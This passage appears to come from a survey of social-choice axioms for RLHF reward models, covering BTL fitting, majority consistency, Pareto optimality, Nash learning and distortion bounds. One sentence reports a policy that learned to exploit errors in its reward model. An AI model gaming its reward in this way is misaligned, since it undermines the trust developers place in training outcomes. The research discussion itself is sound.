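Another simulation had three voters, six candidates and five features. Every ranking is feasible with these numbers, and neither slack program reversed any pair. A BTL fit without a limit on θ would follow the Borda count here, so it could contradict some majorities but no unanimous preference. In a third set of runs, with 25 candidates and 10 features, the researchers raised the penalty weight λ from 0 to 200. The total shortfall of the linear part fell steadily, as the theory predicts. The number of reversed pairs also tended to fall, but not at every step, because the program penalises the size of a shortfall, not the number of reversals.

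*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a profile designed to make BTL fitting fail, at seven sample sizes from 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair. BTL fitting broke both axioms in every run, while LCPO satisfied both with 100 or more comparisons per pair. The simulation confirms that the failure described by the theorem also occurs with noisy data, but it doesn't show how common such profiles are.

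Satisfying the axioms did not help the worse-off group of voters. The survey also measured the value of the top-ranked candidate to the group that liked it less, which was −2 under both methods. Both rank *a* = (2, 1) first, and the minority voters, whose vector is (−1, 0), value *a* less than any other candidate. No rule that satisfies the axioms could have done better on this profile, because 60% of the voters rank *a* first and the majority ranking is feasible, so PMC requires *a* to win.

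The PO result also depends on information that the labels do not contain. In the simulation, voters choose with BTL probabilities, and the two candidates in the unanimous pair are so similar that a voter picks the better one only about 62% of the time. Five labels on this pair would all favor the better candidate about 9% of the time, and 2,000 labels almost never would. LCPO satisfied PO at every sample size because the simulation gave it the unanimous preference as a constraint, but a developer would have to find that preference in the data.

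The PMC result is more informative, because LCPO had to estimate the majorities, and some were very narrow. Only about 52% of the labels favour *a* over its near-copy, so a sample of 100 often has the wrong majority. The features correct this mistake, since any θ that ranks *a* above *b* also ranks both of them above their copies. In this case, the linear restriction that causes problems for BTL fitting makes LCPO more robust to noise.

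### What is known about fine-tuned reward models

Nasipuri and colleagues kept the sentence encoder fixed in their linear models and fitted only θ, whereas developers of working reward models often train the underlying language model too. That training can move the embeddings of two similar responses apart if voters consistently prefer one of them, which a fixed encoder does not allow. A fine-tuned model might therefore reverse fewer of the preferences in its training data. Its error rate on new responses could be higher or lower than the linear model's, and the Habermas Machine results do not show which.

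Measuring violations requires several labels on the same pair, which some public datasets have. MultiPref, HelpSteer and PRISM contain human judgements on chatbot responses, but no published study seems to have used them to count how often a reward model reverses unanimous or majority preferences. In their experiments on real data, Dong and colleagues measured excess loss instead.

The closest evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They fine-tuned reward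 models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

| Training labels for the BTL model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| All labels | 64.8% | 67.8% |

Two larger public reward models, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 65.1% and 63.8% on MultiPref. These accuracies can't be converted into violation rates, because the researchers compared each model with every annotator's label. If three annotators prefer one response and the fourth prefers the other, a model that sides with the majority matches only 75% of the labels. A model with 66% accuracy may therefore have reversed many majorities, or most of its errors may have been unavoidable because the annotators disagreed.

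Zhang and colleagues did separate the pairs by agreement when they measured confidence, the probability a model gives to the response it prefers. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, average confidence was 79% for the model trained on majority labels and 67% for the one trained on all labels. Both models were about as confident when annotators disagreed. This similarity is a weakness if developers want the reward gap to show how divided people are, but it violates neither axiom, because PO and PMC concern only the order of the rewards. The averages also include pairs on which the model preferred the response that the annotators had rejected.

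A later study tests the majority-based repair on language models, though not against the axioms. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained one BTL model on the share of annotators who preferred each response and another on the majority's choice alone. With a 3-billion-parameter language model as the base, they report these accuracies on two public benchmarks:

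| Training data | Benchmark | Vote shares | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

Majority labels improved one of the four results and worsened the other three. The researchers also trained a policy with each reward model and scored its answers with a separate, larger reward model. The policy trained on the majority-label rewards soon deteriorated as it learned to exploit errors in those rewards. Neither benchmark includes the training annotators' votes on its test pairs, so these results cannot show whether majority labels reduced violations of the axioms. They suggest, however, that a loss with better axiomatic guarantees can have drawbacks that the axioms do not capture.

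Even a direct count on MultiPref would be a rough test of PO, because when four randomly chosen annotators agree, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of the population who disagree with them is still 53%. Summarisation data with more votes per pair would give a better test. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studies how agreement between annotators affects reward models, and shows example pairs with 22 votes each. If all 22 annotators agree, the limit falls to about 13%.

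## Should a reward model have to satisfy these axioms?

Few researchers dispute that a reward model should satisfy Pareto optimality (PO) when its features allow it. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) is more controversial. It commits developers to majority rule, although there are serious alternatives, and it requires nothing when majority preferences form a cycle. Some researchers use other standards, such as the average benefit to users or whether each group gets its share of the answers.

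### Noise or disagreement

If voters are noisy observers of one true reward and their answers follow the BTL formula exactly, there is no need to impose these axioms on maximum likelihood. The majority prefers the truly better response in every pair, and with enough data the fit recovers the true order, so PMC holds automatically. This is also true of a linear reward model if the true reward is linear in the features. PO never applies to such a population, because the formula gives every response some chance of winning and so no pair is unanimous. The failures in earlier sections occur only when voters' answers don't fit the model.

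Ge and colleagues reply that people can legitimately disagree because their values or priorities differ, and that it's a mistake to treat such disagreement as error. Data can sometimes show that the noise account is wrong. In the five-voter profile, where three voters rank a over b over c and two rank b over c over a, 60% prefer a to b and everyone prefers b to c. If one true reward lay behind these votes, a would beat c at least as reliably as b does, but only 60% prefer a to c. A good fit is much weaker evidence for the noise account, since a 70–30 split on a single pair is compatible with either explanation. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two, because careless errors vary between occasions much more than values do.

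A developer who treats disagreement between voters as noise around one true ranking still has to choose a model of the noise. If voters' rankings come from a Mallows model, the most probable true ranking is the Kemeny ranking, which satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC). So believing in one true ranking doesn't by itself favour BTL fitting over majority rule.

### Unanimity among people and among principles

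Halpern and colleagues concede the usual objection that Pareto optimality hardly ever applies because large groups are rarely unanimous. They still study unanimity because a method that overrides a unanimous preference ignores the strongest signal of consensus voters can give.

Hollender and Kraiczy answer by treating written principles as the voters, as in their reading of the four-response example. Anthropic has asked annotators to compare responses by explicit principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), and its later method, Constitutional AI, guides the comparisons with a written list of principles. Unanimity becomes common with so few voters. If the preferences under three principles were independent and random, they would all agree on a quarter of pairs. A reward model that violates PO can then give a higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful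 than another. That is hard to defend unless the list leaves out something important.

This version of the argument also has a weak point, because it treats each principle as a direction in the feature space. Hollender and Kraiczy call this a simplifying assumption and base it on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a model's internal representations. Even if the hypothesis is true, honesty may not be one of those concepts.

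Treating principles as voters also makes PMC less attractive. Suppose one response is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest than another but contains instructions for making a poison. It wins by two principles to one, so when a feasible majority ranking exists, PMC requires the reward model to prefer it, no matter how small its advantages or how great the harm. Majority rule among people can be defended on the grounds that everyone's vote counts equally, but there's no obvious reason to count principles equally.

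### Majorities or broad acceptability

The five-voter profile has become a standard example in arguments against BTL training. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, present the same votes with blue, red and green in place of a, b and c. They find it counterintuitive that a fully optimised policy returns red, and they also object that the result depends on an irrelevant alternative. If voters could choose only between blue and red, blue would win by three to two. Adding green makes red the winner, even though no voter's preference between blue and red has changed.

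That argument is especially strong for language models, because the list of candidates in preference data depends on which responses a model happened to generate, while the list in an election usually has some legitimacy of its own.

Defenders of the Borda count, which BTL fitting follows when rewards are unconstrained, can point to the same five ballots, where every voter ranks b first or second and two rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses. It tends to choose a compromise to which no group strongly objects, and it ranks polarising responses lower. Critics answer that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

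The rankings alone don't determine which response does more good. Suppose the three voters value a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 10 and 9. The compromise, b, then has an average value of 9.4, against 6 for a. With the values used earlier, a had the higher average, at 6 against 1.4. The ballots are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can pick the better response in both.

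Another objection to majority rule is that it can ignore minorities. If the same 51% of voters agree on how to rank the responses to every prompt, PMC requires the reward model to adopt their ranking whenever it is feasible, and the other 49% have no influence. Borda is only a partial remedy. It can favour a compromise response when there is one, but with only two responses it also picks the majority's favourite.

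### How likely are cycles?

PMC applies only if the majorities are consistent across the whole set of candidates, so a single cycle is enough to make it inapplicable. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask how likely cycles are. They first prove that, when no pair is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that whenever there is a longer cycle, three of its responses form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to look for cycles of three.

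Three responses can be ranked in six ways. In a simulation over all the ways of dividing a population among these rankings, Liu and colleagues find cycles in about 6% of cases. If each of at least three voters picks a ranking completely at random, cycles become almost certain as responses are added, because the chance of avoiding one shrinks exponentially with the number of responses.

If three voters rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1 in 18. In a larger set of responses, the rankings within separate groups of three are independent, so each group adds another chance of a cycle. With 100 responses, there are 33 such groups, and at least one contains a cycle about 85% of the time. The overall chance of a cycle is higher still, because cycles can also run across groups.

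Liu and colleagues extend the result to the less uniform Luce model. Each response has a fixed weight, and a voter builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The probability of avoiding a cycle still shrinks exponentially, provided the weights stay within fixed limits. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

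The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than that. In the Luce model, the probability that a voter prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the BTL formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If the weights differed, a very large population of such voters would have no majority cycles, and BTL fitting would recover its majority ranking. The cycles appear because a small panel samples that population imperfectly. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 and 101 voters, the sample's majorities match the population's more than 99.9% of the time. This is why the constants in the theorem depend on the number of voters.

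The result is therefore a good guide to what developers will find if a handful of annotators rank many responses, but not to how often the public's preferences are cyclic. The small-panel case is still enough to limit the axiom's usefulness, because a small panel's majority preferences over thousands of candidates will almost certainly contain a cycle, and PMC then places no restriction on the reward model.

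Someone who believes in majority rule could accept a weaker requirement. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, responses always divide into groups such that every response in an earlier group beats every response in a later one. Each group is either a single response or a set that forms a cycle. A reward model could follow the order of the groups, if its features allow it, and rank the responses within each group in any order. This requirement also rules nothing out when one cycle includes all the responses.

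### Giving up the single reward

When majority preferences form a cycle, any reward function must fail to match at least one of them, because its scores put the responses in order. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by doing without a reward function. Developers train a model that takes two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Two policies then compete in a game to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats on average.

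For a fixed prompt and with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this equilibrium is a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which gives each response a probability instead of a rank. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, it gets a probability of one, so on the five-voter profile the rule always returns a. If three responses form a cycle with equal margins, each gets a probability of one third.

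Maura-Rivero and colleagues list what a developer gains. Maximal lotteries satisfy majority consistency and always choose a response that beats all others. They are not affected by exact copies of a response, and they satisfy a probabilistic version of independence from irrelevant alternatives. (Halpern and colleagues caution that near-copies can still change the result, however close they are.)

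Equilibrium policies also satisfy a form of Pareto optimality (PO). Suppose every voter prefers a to b. Then a beats b and does at least as well as b against every other response. If an equilibrium policy sometimes produced b, a policy that always produced a would beat it. No policy can beat an equilibrium policy, so an equilibrium policy never produces b. A rule that uses only the direction of each majority can't guarantee PO when rewards are linear, but that limit doesn't apply here because no linear formula links the responses. The proof assumes exact vote shares, but in practice a neural network estimates them, and it could get a unanimous pair wrong just as a reward model can.

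One property is lost. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, which here means that moving a response up in a ranking should never make it less likely. Take five voters:

- two rank c over a over b;
- one ranks a over b over c;
- one ranks b over c over a;
- one ranks b over a over c.

The majorities form a cycle, each by three votes to two, so each response has a probability of one third. If the last voter now moves c above a, c beats a by four to one, and the equilibrium becomes 20% for a, 60% for b and 20% for c. The extra support for c has made c less likely, because it weakened a, the only response that beats b. This violates monotonicity, which the Borda count, and therefore BTL fitting with free rewards, satisfies.

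Nash learning mixes several responses when majority preferences form a cycle and no response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it doesn't depend on the size of the minority. In one of their examples, a response that beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote gets all the probability.

### Judging by average utility

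Economists often judge a collective decision by its effect on people's welfare instead of by axioms. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply this approach to preference training in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each voter a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could reach divided by the average utility the method's policy reaches, in the worst case over all populations, so the best possible distortion is 1.

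Gölz and colleagues assume voters who differ in values and are also noisy. Each voter compares responses according to their own BTL model, in which a number η controls how consistent their answers are. (Gölz and colleagues write this number as β, but earlier sections use β for the strength of policy optimisation.) At η = 5, a voter who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

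Some loss is unavoidable. Let 20% of voters value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At η = 5, every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50. The few who care a great deal about a vote for it nearly every time, and the many who mildly prefer something else vote against it only about 62% of the time. Slightly adjusting the size of the minority makes the split exact. Nothing in the answers then distinguishes a from the rest, although its average utility is about two and a half times as high. If each voter answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

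(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is 2.53 at η = 5. The table gives the bounds for large η.

| Method | Policy free to move | Policy kept near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| BTL reward training | between about η and η²/4 | grows exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |

Nash learning matches the best possible guarantee in both settings. The proof relies on the equilibrium policy winning at least half of its comparisons with any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the chance of winning a comparison by linear functions of the two policies' average utilities. At η = 5, these bounds imply that the equilibrium policy would win less than half the time against a rival whose average utility was more than 2.53 times its own, so no permitted rival can have an average that high.

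The same argument applies to any single response that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other. Majority rule therefore has some welfare justification, but only because the comparisons are noisy. Suppose 51% of voters value a at 0.01 and b at 0, while 49% value a at 0 and b at 1. If everyone always reports their true preference, a wins, even though its average utility is about 96 times lower than b's. With noisy answers at η = 5, the 51% answer almost at random because they barely care which response wins, so b wins 74% of the comparisons. PMC is defined on complete rankings, so it would count the majority of true preferences, whereas the welfare guarantee requires a majority of noisy comparisons.

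BTL training does worst when the policy has to stay near its starting point. In a construction by Gölz and colleagues, almost all comparisons involve a popular response, c, which the starting model almost never produces, so the policy can realistically choose only between a and b. Most voters value a at 1/η and b at 0, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and a at 0. Because the minority supports b so strongly, b beats c slightly more often than a does. b therefore gets the higher reward, although a has the higher average utility. At η = 5, with a minority of 2.5%, a's average utility is about eight times b's. At η = 10, a minority of 0.016% is enough, and the ratio is about 600.

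This result relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when developers draw the compared responses from the starting model, as many do. If developers choose the two responses in each comparison jointly instead of drawing them independently, the distortion of BTL training can be arbitrarily large, even at a fixed η.

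An and Du object to the axiomatic approach because its guarantees usually concern the worst case rather than realistic data. The objection applies equally to distortion. All these bounds also treat one prompt at a time and let each response have its own reward, so they don't measure the harm done when a linear reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. Not everyone accepts average utility as the goal, either. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would prefer the first.

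### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues want the policy to reflect how many people hold each view. If voters split 50.1% to 49.9% between two responses, both BTL training and Nash learning, when fully optimised, always produce the first, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the result. Their axiom, *population-proportional alignment*, requires the policy to produce each response with a probability of at least some positive fraction of the share of voters who rank it first. The fraction may depend on the profile, and a fraction of one means exact proportionality.

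Picking a voter at random and returning that voter's favourite response would achieve this perfectly. But pairwise answers generally don't show how many people rank each response first, so no method based on them can match this rule in every case. Kim and colleagues work out which first-place shares are compatible with the pairwise tally and build a policy from those. Their method also satisfies PO and monotonicity, and it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

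Pairwise tallies sometimes determine how many voters rank each option first. In the five-voter profile, 60% prefer a to b, so at most 60% can rank a first and at most 40% can rank b first. Nobody can rank c first, because everyone prefers b to c. The shares must add up to 100%, so they are 60% for a and 40% for b. A proportional policy would produce a and b in those proportions, whereas majority consistency for policies would require a every time. No policy can satisfy both, and Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version of their method that trades one against the other.

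Proportionality suits questions of taste or opinion better than questions of fact or safety. If 3% of annotators prefer a false or dangerous answer, few developers would want to serve it to 3% of users. The axiom also counts only first choices, so a compromise answer that everyone ranks second gets no share.

### From the order of rewards to the policy

Users see responses sampled from a policy, not the reward model itself, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good axiomatic properties need not produce a policy that shares them. If every voter prefers a to b and the reward model agrees, training raises the odds of a against b but doesn't guarantee that a becomes more likely than b. If the starting model produces b ten times as often as a, and a's reward is 0.3 higher, then at β = 5 the trained policy still produces b about twice as often.

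When developers optimise very hard and the starting model can produce every response, only the top-ranked response matters. The reversed pair at the bottom of the four-response ranking would then do no harm, while the five-voter failure would determine what every user sees. But real policies stay close to their starting point, and the model may almost never write the best-rated response. Replacing PO and PMC with a weaker requirement about the top response alone could therefore miss harmful errors lower in the ranking. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, the reward model correctly ranks c first, and the damage comes entirely from the order of the two responses below it.
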